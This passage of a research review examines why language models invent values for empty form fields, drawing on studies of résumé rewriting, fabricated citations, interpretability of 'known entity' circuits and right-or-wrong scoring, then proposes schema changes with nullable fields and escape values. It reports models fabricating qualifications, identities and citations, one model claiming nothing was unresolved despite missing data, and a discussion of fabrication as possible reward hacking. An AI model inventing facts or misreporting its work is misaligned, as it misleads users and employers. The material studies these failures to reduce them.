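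Their filter asks another model for its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 1, and keeps a draft of *K* claims only if the product of these scores reaches a threshold:

$$s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_K \ge \tau$$

If every claim has a confidence of 0.95, a three-claim biography scores 0.86 and a ten-claim one scores 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, only the short one passes. The system can abstain when no draft is good enough. An older method instead deletes the doubtful claims from a draft, which often left biographies incomplete at high targets. Even so, when the average included refusals, a model acting as judge rated the cut biographies higher. This result comes from only one model, but a developer who tuned a system to score well with such a judge would discourage refusals.

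Emmenegger and colleagues gave the same permission to be brief in every case, so their results don't show how many guesses it prevented.

### How rewritten résumés go wrong

Job seekers often ask a model to adapt a résumé to a job description. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, sort the resulting errors into four types:

- Temporal fabrication puts a technology into a job that ended before it existed. A role from 2019 to 2021 might gain experience with LangChain, a programming tool released in 2022.
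- Cross-domain contamination swaps in terms from a neighbouring field. In one test, work with Amazon's cloud services became work with Microsoft's.
- Structural mutation merges or drops entries, so that eight achievements become four or five vaguer ones.
- Content fabrication invents specifics such as an employer, a certificate or a 90% improvement in speed.

Structural mutation removes true statements without adding false ones, so it is an omission, while the others can all produce fabrications. According to Indukuri and Agrawal, content fabrication is the hardest to detect, because an invented figure looks like a plausible achievement and checking it requires the candidate's actual work history.

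Indukuri and Agrawal had three models rewrite 25 synthetic résumés, without any safeguards, for job descriptions designed to provoke these errors. They detected 2.48 errors per résumé for GPT-4.1-nano, 4.44 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.36 for GPT-4o-mini. Between 79% and 89% of the errors were cross-domain contamination, but that share is weak evidence about ordinary résumés, because most of the job descriptions asked for particular cloud services and the contamination detector searched for the names of cloud services. The content fabrication detector checked only company names and job titles, so it would have missed an invented certificate.

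Indukuri and Agrawal found that explicit rules against changing facts reduced GPT-4.1-nano's detected errors to zero at a temperature of 0, the only setting in which they tested the rules alone. Their full system adds several more layers of checks, but its figures need to be interpreted with care because one layer uses the same code as the contamination detector and has already removed anything the detector could find.

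Invented employers may be less common than invented skills. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes a system that adds text to a candidate's job entries only if it comes from the candidate's own records. Abhinav saw no invented company names in 18 runs for one candidate, and rightly calls this an observation rather than a validated result. Even without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano made no detected changes to company names or job titles in 25 rewrites, so Abhinav's 18 runs are weak evidence that the system's design helped.

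### Ten résumés and 180 runs

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, ran the most detailed of these résumé experiments. Takano wrote ten synthetic résumés and two job descriptions for each. The candidate met about 75% of the requirements in one description and 45% in the other. For every résumé, Takano also listed each claim it made and a set of plausible things it did not contain, such as certificates and tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each job under three conditions, which makes 180 runs:

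- The ordinary prompt neither encouraged nor prohibited invention.
- The strict prompt added rules against unsupported additions, stronger wording, reinterpreting one field as another and covering up gaps.
- In the third condition, the model used the ordinary prompt and a person then corrected the result.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each output with the original résumé and the lists, and reported every unsupported claim as a "finding". The table also includes a smaller run with a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

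| | Ordinary prompt | Strict factual rules | Ordinary prompt and human review | Claude Fable 5, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Outputs with an unsupported claim | 96.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Findings per output | 6.80 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 4.65 |
| Outputs with an invented identity | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted requirement claimed | 47% | 5% | 2% | 11% |

The strict rules had a large effect. They lowered the share of affected outputs for 15 of the 20 résumé-job pairs and raised it for none. The model also kept 99.2% of the original claims under the strict rules, compared with 97.6% under the ordinary prompt. But half of the outputs still contained something the rules prohibited, usually a new claim with no basis in the résumé.

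### The résumé's form and the employer's wishes

Takano left names and contact details out of the résumés for privacy, but the ordinary prompt produced a complete header with an invented name in 6 of 60 outputs. A job description doesn't specify the applicant's name, so these headers almost certainly came from the expectation that a résumé starts with one. A model could learn this from its training text, as the radiology models learned to mention earlier scans. The expectation didn't always lead to fabrication, since the other 54 outputs had no invented identity. A placeholder such as "[Name]" would also have completed the header without inventing anyone.

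To test a different pressure, each job description asked for one qualification that the candidate lacked, such as a certificate, a tool or a level of a language. Takano could score 19 of these 20 planted requirements. With the ordinary prompt, the model implied that the candidate had the missing qualification in 47% of outputs. It was most likely to do so when the requirement was close to something in the candidate's real background. For example, it turned marketing experience into "employer-branding strategy".

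These inventions also made the résumés look better. On a five-point scale for how well a résumé matched the job, the judge gave 4.88 to résumés written with the ordinary prompt and 4.55 to those written under the strict rules. A company that chose its prompt by this score would therefore pick the one that leads to more fabrication.

Most findings could have come from either pressure. Of the 408 findings in the ordinary condition, 237 were new claims with no basis in the résumé. A model might add an achievement because résumé entries usually have one, or because the employer wants to see it. To measure unprompted invention, Takano kept some tools, including the design program Figma, out of every job description. But a description of a design job could still lead a model to add Figma, even if the description didn't name it.

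To separate the two pressures, an experimenter would need four versions of the task, all based on the same record of a person's career.

| | With a job description | Without a job description |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | Rewrite this résumé for this job | Improve this résumé |
| Plain prose | Describe the experience relevant to this job | Describe this person's career |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the employer's wishes, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the résumé's form. The outputs should be of similar length, because a longer text has more room for unsupported claims. Takano ran only the top-left version.

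Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used something close to the version in the top right. They removed the opening summaries from 2,245 real résumés and had models write new ones from the remaining sections, with no job description. They were testing whether models prefer their own writing when screening candidates, so they compared the summaries' appeal rather than their truthfulness. Checking such summaries against lists of claims like Takano's would supply part of the missing control.

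Takano's existing data could also help show whether the employer's wishes cause much of the invention. If they do, the model should invent more for the job that fits the candidate less well, but Takano reports only combined results for the two kinds of job description.

Outputs for candidates with two specialties had an average of 7.92 findings, compared with 6.12 for other candidates. The model altered roles or the scope of work 12 times in 12 outputs for a designer who also built websites, and 36 times for someone with experience in German law and in localization, the adaptation of products for other countries. It tended to blend the two careers, and gave the designer the invented title "Design Engineer". This may be because résumés usually present one coherent career, but there was only one résumé for each level of difference between the specialties, so the pattern could also come from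 the particular résumés.

### What the reviewer missed

The human reviewer, Takano, worked through each output in a fixed order, using the list of true claims. The table shows the findings before and after this review.

| Type of finding | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item from the list of absent qualifications | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 64% |
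| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" or "prototype" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 55% |

A missing "basic" in front of a skill is much harder to notice than a stranger's name at the top of a résumé. The strict rules worked best on dropped qualifiers like this, eliminating them entirely, while the reviewer often missed them. The reviewer did better on the planted requirements, probably because the last step of the procedure was to check the output against the job description.

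Takano argues that review gave a "categorical guarantee" against invented identities that no prompt achieved. That claim is too strong, because the reviewer removed all six invented identities but six is a small number, and the 60 outputs written under the strict rules also contained none. Nobody has yet tested review and the strict rules together in this experiment.

One reviewer's results can't show how well reviewers in general would do. Takano knew the material unusually well and had a complete list of true claims, which a recruiter would rarely have, but had no software to highlight changes from the original. Takano also mistakenly confirmed one output without editing it, and introduced an error into another that had none.

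### How far to trust the counts

To check the judge, Takano assessed 20 outputs before seeing its verdicts, and their verdicts matched on 17. After reviewing the other three, Takano concluded that the judge's verdicts were correct on 18 of the 20. The disagreements all concerned mild embellishments, where it is hard to tell whether a phrase adds a claim or rewords one.

Two of the three disagreements involved outputs written under the strict rules, although the sample contained only five such outputs. These often had one or two findings, so a single doubtful phrase could decide whether an output counted as fabricated. The 50.0% figure is therefore less certain than the drop from 6.80 findings per output to 0.92, which is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

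Claude Fable 5 produced one rewrite for each of the 20 pairs. It claimed the planted requirement in 2 of 19 cases (11%), well below Sonnet's 47%, so it seems to have been less influenced by the employer's wishes. It invented no names, but a model that invented them in 10% of outputs, as Sonnet did, would still have about a 12% chance of inventing none in 20. Most of the problems found in its rewrites were new unsupported claims. Takano did not give it the strict rules, so the experiment can't show whether this newer model would follow them more closely than Sonnet did.

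## Why models fill a slot when they lack the evidence

GPT-5.5 wrote in prose that a post had no replies to read, but then described replies when filling in a form. Other models invented replies in both the prose and the form. Researchers have offered four explanations for behaviour like this. The model may not detect that it lacks the answer. It may detect this but have nowhere to report it. Training may reward completing a request more than abstaining. Or the text so far may make some specific value the most likely continuation.

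More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since training could be why a specific value is the most likely continuation. But they lead to different predictions, and some of the results already reported are strong evidence against one or another of them.

### Undetected gaps

The simplest explanation is ignorance:

1. A model can decline for lack of evidence only if something in its computation registers the lack.
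2. When a model fills an unsupported slot, nothing has registered it.
3. The model therefore treats the slot like any other and fills it.

If this were the only reason, the format would hardly matter. A model would invent as much in prose as in a form, and it would not use escape values.

Failing to notice missing evidence doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 filled in the form, because the model was almost always honest about the same posts in prose. The form doesn't seem to have distracted it from the missing replies either, since it declined to answer whenever the form included a value for doing so. The explanation also fits GPT-5.6 Sol poorly, because that model could spot the missing data in Rocchia's logs but usually didn't mention it.

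The open-weight models that invented reactions in nearly all their prose answers may have failed to detect that evidence was missing. This explanation is also more plausible for references and biographies than for tickets, because a ticket can include a note such as "call audio not transcribed", while a prompt doesn't show which papers a model can't recall. Researchers have examined models' internal activity to find out whether they detect gaps in their own knowledge.

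### Internal signs of missing knowledge

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in models' internal activity that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the activity along these directions could make a model refuse to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes the model say it has too little information to answer. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which inhibit this circuit and let the model answer. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not activate these features, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

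This mechanism seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has the requested fact. Anthropic reports that it can misfire when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The default refusal then switches off, and the model makes up a plausible answer. This would fit many fabricated references and biographical details, where a model has learned the researcher's name but not the page numbers. The ignorance explanation is partly right in such cases, because the model detects the familiar name but not the missing fact.

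Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer more directly. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score *z* for every possible token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an admission such as "I don't know" (the set *A*) and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens (the set *C*):

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

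A positive value means the model leans towards answering. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, an answerable question had a higher value than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the value partly distinguished the two. On average, though, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive value, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's components. Those in earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly.

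Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. The 81% figure can't establish that by itself, because the 27% may be exactly the questions whose gap the model missed. Their other result is better evidence. A small classifier reading the same components made the correct decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, and its gains carried over to benchmarks it wasn't trained on. So for some questions, the models contained usable information about the gap, but that information did not determine their answers.

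Something similar holds for tool calls. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict just before the model wrote an argument whether it would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens, a common measure of confidence. The probe was less accurate outside the dataset and model they trained it on.

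In these errors, though, the right value was available in the user's instruction or the results of earlier calls, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing altogether. A probe can also do well by learning which arguments are hard to fill correctly, without detecting that a particular value is wrong.

In Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model distinguished the model's fabricated citations from its real ones with an AUC of 0.886, while a measure of each question's difficulty reached 0.522. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the citations, no better than chance. The first probe therefore seems to detect something specific to citations rather than truth in general. Because it read the tokens of the citation itself, it can't show that the signal was present before the model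 started writing the citation, when the model would have had to stop to avoid fabricating one.

None of these experiments compared answers to the same question in prose and in a form. They weaken the idea that models simply can't detect what information they lack, but they don't explain why GPT-5.5 behaved so differently in the two formats.

### No room for the admission

The second explanation starts where ignorance fails:

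1. The model registers that the evidence is missing.
2. Every output that the format permits asserts a specific value.
3. The model follows the format even when this means asserting something unsupported.
4. The model therefore invents a value.

It predicts that models will largely stop fabricating once the format lets them say they lack the evidence, and that invented values will be concentrated in fields where they can't say so. GPT-5.5's results closely match both predictions. The model stopped fabricating when escape values were available, and most of the values it invented on the tickets were in the enum field.

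The third premise is easy to overlook, and it isn't true of every model. Haiku 4.5 was given the same required fields and refused in prose. The premise becomes unnecessary only when a mask blocks such a refusal.

Models often leave escape values unused, which counts against this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and most of the open-weight models rarely or never used the escape values in Usman's forms about the posts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found much the same with references. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, in JSON, and told it to leave an empty string in any field it was unsure about. The prompt did not offer the option of listing fewer papers. Of the 100 records, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

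Permission to abstain also matters when the format already leaves room for it. The models in Naboulsi's study answered in prose, so they could always have admitted uncertainty. Under a neutral prompt, about two thirds of their responses contained a citation. When the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share fell to 32%. That figure includes real citations, so it measures caution rather than fabrication. Still, the instruction can't have worked by creating a place to admit uncertainty. An escape value may likewise indicate that the developer would accept such an admission, in addition to giving the model a place for it.

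### Demands for short answers

When a prompt asks for a brief answer, a model can still say "unknown" but has little room to qualify what it says. Kalai and colleagues contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". Their birthday question requires the format "DD-MM", which rules out the second answer even though it would have been true. A model that knows only the season must then either leave out what it knows or give an exact date that it doesn't know.

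*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 17 models, compares resistance to hallucination under a neutral system instruction and one that asks for concise answers. Giskard, the company behind the benchmark, describes this test in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*. The Decoder, a news site, reports that requests for brevity reduced this resistance by as much as 20% in some cases. It also reports the benchmark's explanation, which is that an accurate refutation often needs more words than a false claim.

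The 20% drop is the largest, not a typical one. The explanation also fits some questions better than others. Correcting a user's false belief takes a sentence or two, but "unknown" is as short as any mood or date a model might fill in. Brevity should therefore do more harm when the honest response is a correction or a hedge than when it is a blank.

Asking for a long answer can also lead a model to fabricate. When Naboulsi asked models that had been through post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) for a thorough answer of several paragraphs, without mentioning sources, the share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 45%. A longer text has more room for both qualifications and inventions, so neither short nor long answers are safe in general.

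### Right-or-wrong scoring

The third explanation looks at what training rewards:

1. Training makes a model more likely to do whatever scores well.
2. The scoring gives credit for correct answers and none for admitting ignorance.
3. Models therefore learn to answer even when they are unsure.

If this account is right, models trained differently should invent content at different rates, and giving credit for abstaining should reduce invention. Kalai and colleagues make the best-known argument for it. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing is better than leaving a question blank. In the birthday question, a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

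It is easy to work out what a different scoring rule would favour for a single field. Suppose that a correct value scores 1, null scores 0, and a wrong value costs *c* points. If the model's value has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for filling the field is

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times c$$

Filling beats null when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, and so

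$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With *c* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should fill the field only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule the other way round, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a confidence threshold *t*. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

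The number of permitted values matters too. The table shows the expected score of a blind guess, assuming that all values are equally likely.

| Field | Chance of being right | Score if *c* = 0 | Score if *c* = 3 | Penalty that makes guessing pointless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | +0.50 | −1.00 | 1 |
| One of three moods | 1/3 | +0.33 | −1.67 | 0.5 |
| A birthday | 1/365 | +0.003 | −2.99 | 0.003 |

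A tiny penalty for errors is enough to discourage a model from guessing a birthday at random, but a field with only a few allowed values needs a much larger one. A developer who wants the model to leave yes-or-no fields blank when it doesn't know the answer would have to penalize an error at least as much as they reward a correct answer.

The rule assumes that null is allowed. On a form without an escape value, the model's alternative is to break the format. If breaking the format costs *b* points, filling the field is the better choice whenever

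$$p > \frac{c - b}{1 + c}$$

If training penalizes a broken format more than a wrong value, the right-hand side is negative and the model should fill the field no matter how poor its guess. This would explain why GPT-5.5 abstained when the schema allowed it and invented values when it didn't. Usman suggests a similar cause, that developers train models to follow schemas as a hard rule but to abstain only as a soft preference. The conjecture is reasonable, but Usman tested finished models and did not observe how OpenAI scored them in training.

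### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues prove what a test-taker should do under right-or-wrong scoring, but they don't train a model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The benchmarks they list rank finished models, and a company may use different scores in training. They think developers optimize models to do well on the benchmarks, which is a plausible but extra assumption.

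Scoring can't be the only source of invention, according to "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025). Much of the paper concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text before anyone scores its answers. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai et al. expect the resulting model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. They also acknowledge that later training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions.

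A more serious problem for explaining the effect of format is that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing in prose as much as in a form. We therefore wouldn't expect GPT-5.5's honest prose answers from the basic argument alone. To explain them, we also need an assumption about how training treats broken formats, such as the penalty *b* above.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) ran part of the missing experiment on rewards by giving models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Like the paired training on shopping questions, this shows that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not that ordinary rewards caused models to invent things in the first place.

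### Which part of training?

The differences between the three Claude models in Usman's study suggest that training matters but can't show which part of it does. Naboulsi looked more closely by testing the same models at successive stages of training. The main experiment tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and OLMo 2 13B), each as a base model straight from pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training, and in its final form. Each of the 12 versions answered 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine under several prompts.

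After fine-tuning on examples, the odds that a response contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high as in the base models. They were about 17 times as high as in the base models after preference training, and did not rise further in the final stage. Most of the increase therefore came from imitating example answers, before the stages that reward one answer over another. This fits poorly with an explanation based on rewards, unless whoever chose the examples favoured answers that looked complete and well sourced.

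The effect of the prompt also depended on training. A request for at least two academic citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, but lowered it in the three base models from 9% to 1%. The base models rarely did as asked, so their lower rate doesn't show that they are more honest. Only 5% of the OLMo base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76% for its final version. When Naboulsi added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the request raised its fabrication rate from 48% to 72%, for unknown reasons.

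The request for a long answer served as a control for length. It led to fabricated citations in 45% of responses, far less often than the explicit request for citations did. However, a response counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is, so a response with more citations has more chances to be counted. Adjusting for the number of citations considerably reduced the difference between base and post-trained models but didn't eliminate it.

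Naboulsi asked whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi predicted that, if so, training would raise fabrication most for questions whose real sources are obscure, but it did not. However, a simple judge that used only surface features of citations, without checking that the works exist, scored the final OLMo model's answers higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. The number of citations accounted for almost all of this difference. An evaluator who counts sources without looking them up would therefore reward fabrication, but it is unknown whether the people or programs that trained these models did so. Naboulsi concedes that plain instruction-following could explain the same results.

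The percentages are probably too high, since the automated judge that checked the citations tended to mark real ones as fabricated. Under Naboulsi's originally registered scoring method, asking for citations caused a smaller but still large rise in the post-trained fabrication rate, from 32% to 57%.

### The likeliest continuation

The fourth explanation needs no rewards:

1. A model chooses its next token according to the probabilities that it computes from the text so far.
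2. In the text it learned from, a label or heading of a given kind is nearly always followed by a specific value.
3. A typical value is therefore likelier than an admission, even when the evidence is missing.

The first premise explains nothing by itself, because everything a model writes is a fairly likely continuation of something. The explanation therefore depends on the second premise, which predicts that invented values will look typical of their slot, and that changing how often the training text fills a slot will change how often the model fills it.

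In the radiology experiment, deleting comparisons from the training reports removed nearly all of them from the model's output, which confirmed the second prediction. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, show how such habits can form. They trained small models on synthetic biographies that always gave six details, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models first learned which values were common overall, without learning whose they were. They began to connect values with individuals only after a plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people to learn. At the same time, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. No biography left a detail blank, so the models had no examples of an unknown birthplace to imitate.

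Invented references seem to be assembled from typical parts. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a reference to a nonexistent marketing paper whose authors, opening title words and journal came partly from different real publications. The model's titles and first authors were accurate once papers were moderately cited, but its venues and page numbers were accurate only for papers with far more citations. A reference can therefore begin with details the model has memorized and continue with details that are only plausible.

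The form of a prompt can also affect whether a model fabricates an answer. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, and told it to answer in one word, it instead explained that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The unfinished sentence works much like a field label. But the second prompt also looked like a conversation, the setting in which the model had learned to decline, so the missing word alone doesn't explain the difference.

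This explanation doesn't easily account for GPT-5.5's results on forms. The label "sentiment" came before the value in both versions, yet the model never invented a mood when the schema listed the escape value "insufficient_evidence". Listing that value does make it a more likely continuation, since the schema is part of the text so far, but similar reasoning could explain almost any result. The explanation works better for genre templates, where researchers can inspect or change the training text, than for commercial models' schemas, where they can't.

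It may also help explain Naboulsi's puzzle about fine-tuning. Example answers are training text too, and if nearly all of them complete the request, a model could learn to do the same by imitation, even without a reward for guessing. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same base model on two sets of examples that differ only in how often the answer includes a note that information is missing.

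### People who answer without evidence

People also fill slots when they lack evidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, and that some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers to discourage this. In opinion surveys, some people will give a view on a law that does not exist, but fewer do so when the question offers "don't know" as an answer. An escape value had a similar effect on GPT-5.5. When an interviewer presses witnesses to describe something they did not see, they may guess, and can later remember the guess as something they saw.

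The survey comparison is loose, because a respondent may infer from the law's name what it would probably do and give a sincere opinion about that, while a model that reports the mood of an untranscribed caller is making a factual claim. The comparison with witnesses fails because filling in a form does not change a model's parameters. The model carries no false memory into the next conversation, although the invented value can still cause errors later in the same one. People also face consequences that a model doesn't. As Kalai and colleagues note, someone who makes up birthdays will soon be embarrassed, whereas a model learns not to make them up only if its training penalizes the invention or shows it examples of declining.

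## Ways to let a slot stay empty

Few developers can change how a model learned to handle missing evidence, but they write the forms it fills in. The ticket form required a sentiment, at least one complaint and a quotation, even for a call that nobody had transcribed. A few changes would let a model complete it without making anything up.

### Rewriting the ticket form

The quotation field is the easiest to fix, by changing its type from `"string"` to `["string", "null"]`. GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the original field, but a program that counts quotations would count that text as a quotation. The program can recognise null without interpreting any text.

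The sentiment field needs a fourth value, such as "insufficient_evidence". Null would also work, but only if the list of values includes it. OpenAI's example of a nullable enum, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, allows null in the type but lists only "F" and "C" as values. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to match both the type and the list, so null would fail. OpenAI's software may accept null anyway, but it is safer to list it.

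The complaints field required at least one entry. Without that minimum, the model can return an empty list, but an empty list could mean either that the customer had no complaints or that nobody knows whether they had any. If the field also accepts null, the model can return an empty list when the transcript contains no complaints and null when the transcript is missing.

Barali and Paudel report that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas require at least one entry in a list of strings or objects. In their tests, showing models a minimum of three or five entries, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Lists did not get longer for documents that already held enough items, so the models were padding to reach the minimum.

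Even with these three changes, a program still has to inspect every field to learn whether the model had any information to use. In *Structured output generating meaningless data* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply recommends a required status field with values such as "extracted" and "insufficient_info". This field should probably come first, because OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema and would otherwise write a mood and a quotation before reaching the status. There seems to be no published test of the two positions.

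A status can also be wrong. For most of Rocchia's logs with missing data, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that nothing was unresolved. And the schema would accept a record that contradicts itself, such as one with a status of "insufficient_info" and an invented quotation.

Another reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data* suggests a choice between two objects, which rules out that contradiction. Applied to the ticket, it looks like this:

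```json
{"type": "object", "properties": {"outcome": {"anyOf": [
  {"type": "object", "properties": {
    "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["extracted"]},
    "customer_sentiment": {"type": "string", "enum":
      ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated", "insufficient_evidence"]},
    "main_complaints": {"type": ["array", "null"], "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "representative_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}},
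   "required": ["status", "customer_sentiment", "main_complaints",
                "representative_quote"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
  {"type": "object", "properties": {
    "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["insufficient_information"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["status", "reason"],
   "additionalProperties": false}]}},
 "required": ["outcome"], "additionalProperties": false}
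```

The schema needs the "outcome" layer because OpenAI does not accept a choice at the top level. The second object is a structured refusal, much like the one Opus 4.8 improvised on the tickets, but the receiving program is now built to handle it. The first object keeps its escape values because a partial transcript might show a complaint but nothing worth quoting.

OpenAI and Anthropic already return their own refusal signal, but only when the model declines a request on safety grounds, not when a document is empty.

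### Null and an omitted key

A developer could instead make a field optional, so that the model can leave out the key. Documentation from dottxt (also known as .txt) uses a contact record to distinguish a missing key from a null value. The key "nickname" is optional, and if it is missing, nobody asked or the question does not apply. The key "middle_name" is always present, and null means "we asked, but the answer is unknown".

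The difference matters when someone later counts the records. A missing key is also ambiguous, because the model may have overlooked the field or reached its length limit. If the field is required but can be null, software can catch a missing key as an error.

A null value can mean either that a person has no middle name or that the text never mentions one. The difference hardly matters for a name, but a clinician needs to know whether a patient has no allergies or whether nobody asked. A field like allergies needs separate values for "none" and "not discussed".

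### What the providers allow

The three large providers treat optional fields differently. The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current guides and Google Cloud's *Structured output*.

| Provider | Fields that the model may omit | Advice on missing information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, though a field may accept null | Tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence |
| Anthropic | Up to 24 per request | None |
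| Google Cloud | All, unless the developer marks them as required | None, but a warning that the model falls back on its training data |

OpenAI's advice is sound, but the guide's example forms for a calendar event and a research paper don't follow it, because they have no nullable fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) has a better example, a form for meeting notes that accepts null for a task's owner and due date if nobody specified them.

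Anthropic also limits a request to 16 fields that allow more than one type, including nullable fields. A form could therefore have at most 40 fields that are either optional or nullable, far too few for a long tax return. An enum that includes the string "insufficient_evidence" counts toward neither limit. Anthropic sets these limits because each optional field roughly doubles part of the rules its software has to compile, and it advises developers to make fields required where possible. This advice is reasonable for a field with a harmless default, such as a unit of temperature, but on a form for incomplete documents it could remove the model's option to leave a field empty instead of inventing a value.

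Google Cloud warns that if the prompt lacks context, "the model generates responses mainly based on the data it was trained on". When extracting data from an invoice, the model can then fill a field with a value that isn't on the invoice.

### When a library changes the form

Many developers describe the form in Pydantic, a Python library, and let the provider's software convert it to JSON Schema. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support this, but the resulting schema may have different rules from the original.

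Classmethod's *A Thorough Comparison of Structured Output in OpenAI, Gemini, and Claude* gives an example address form in which the country defaults to "Japan", and warns that OpenAI's strict mode ignores the default. An ordinary Python program can omit the country and get "Japan", but strict mode makes the country a required string, so the model has to write one for every address. The default is not much better, since software that enters "Japan" for an unknown country also makes up a value. *Optional fields with OpenAI Structured Output* describes the same conflict in Zod, a JavaScript library, where a developer might mark a person's job and age as optional although strict mode requires every field.

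Google's conversion can also return nulls that developers don't want. In *Make Structured Output not return null fields* (T_L2), a developer wanted empty keys left out to save tokens, but fields declared as "integer or nothing" came back as nulls. Changing the declaration fixed this.

Anthropic enforces a minimum list length only when it is 0 or 1. Its libraries generally move unsupported limits into a field's description, and some then check the reply against the original schema. A minimum of three would therefore usually still reach the model as text, and a library that checks replies would reject a truthful list of two. The simplest precaution is to print the schema the library sends.

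### Gaps in prose templates

A prose template can have escape values too. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, asked three models for SOAP notes and told them to write "No information provided" in any section that the conversation did not support. Faisal also told them not to "add normal exam findings", which would rule out stock phrases like "Alert, in no acute distress". Every version of the prompt included both instructions, so the study can't show how much they helped.

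The wording used to mark a gap can be ambiguous. In notes from an in-person consultation, "No information provided" under the examination heading could mean that the doctor did not examine the patient, or that the doctor did but never described the examination aloud. A placeholder such as "[examination findings, if any]" prompts the doctor, who knows which is true, to complete the entry.

A prompt for references can ask for "up to five" instead of "exactly five". Barali and Paudel tested a similar change on lists extracted from documents. The share of lists with too many entries was 34.5% with no number in the prompt, 42.7% with "up to" a number, and 50.9% with "exactly" that number. So "up to" is better than "exactly", but a model may still treat the limit as a target.

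They had more success with a line added to a schema that showed a minimum of k items: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." The share of lists with too many entries fell to about 31%. But the models missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt had no number. Four of the larger models, including Kimi K3, still wrote longer lists than they did without a number. Nobody has tried the line on references from memory, where a model has no document to check.

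### Police reports with bracketed gaps

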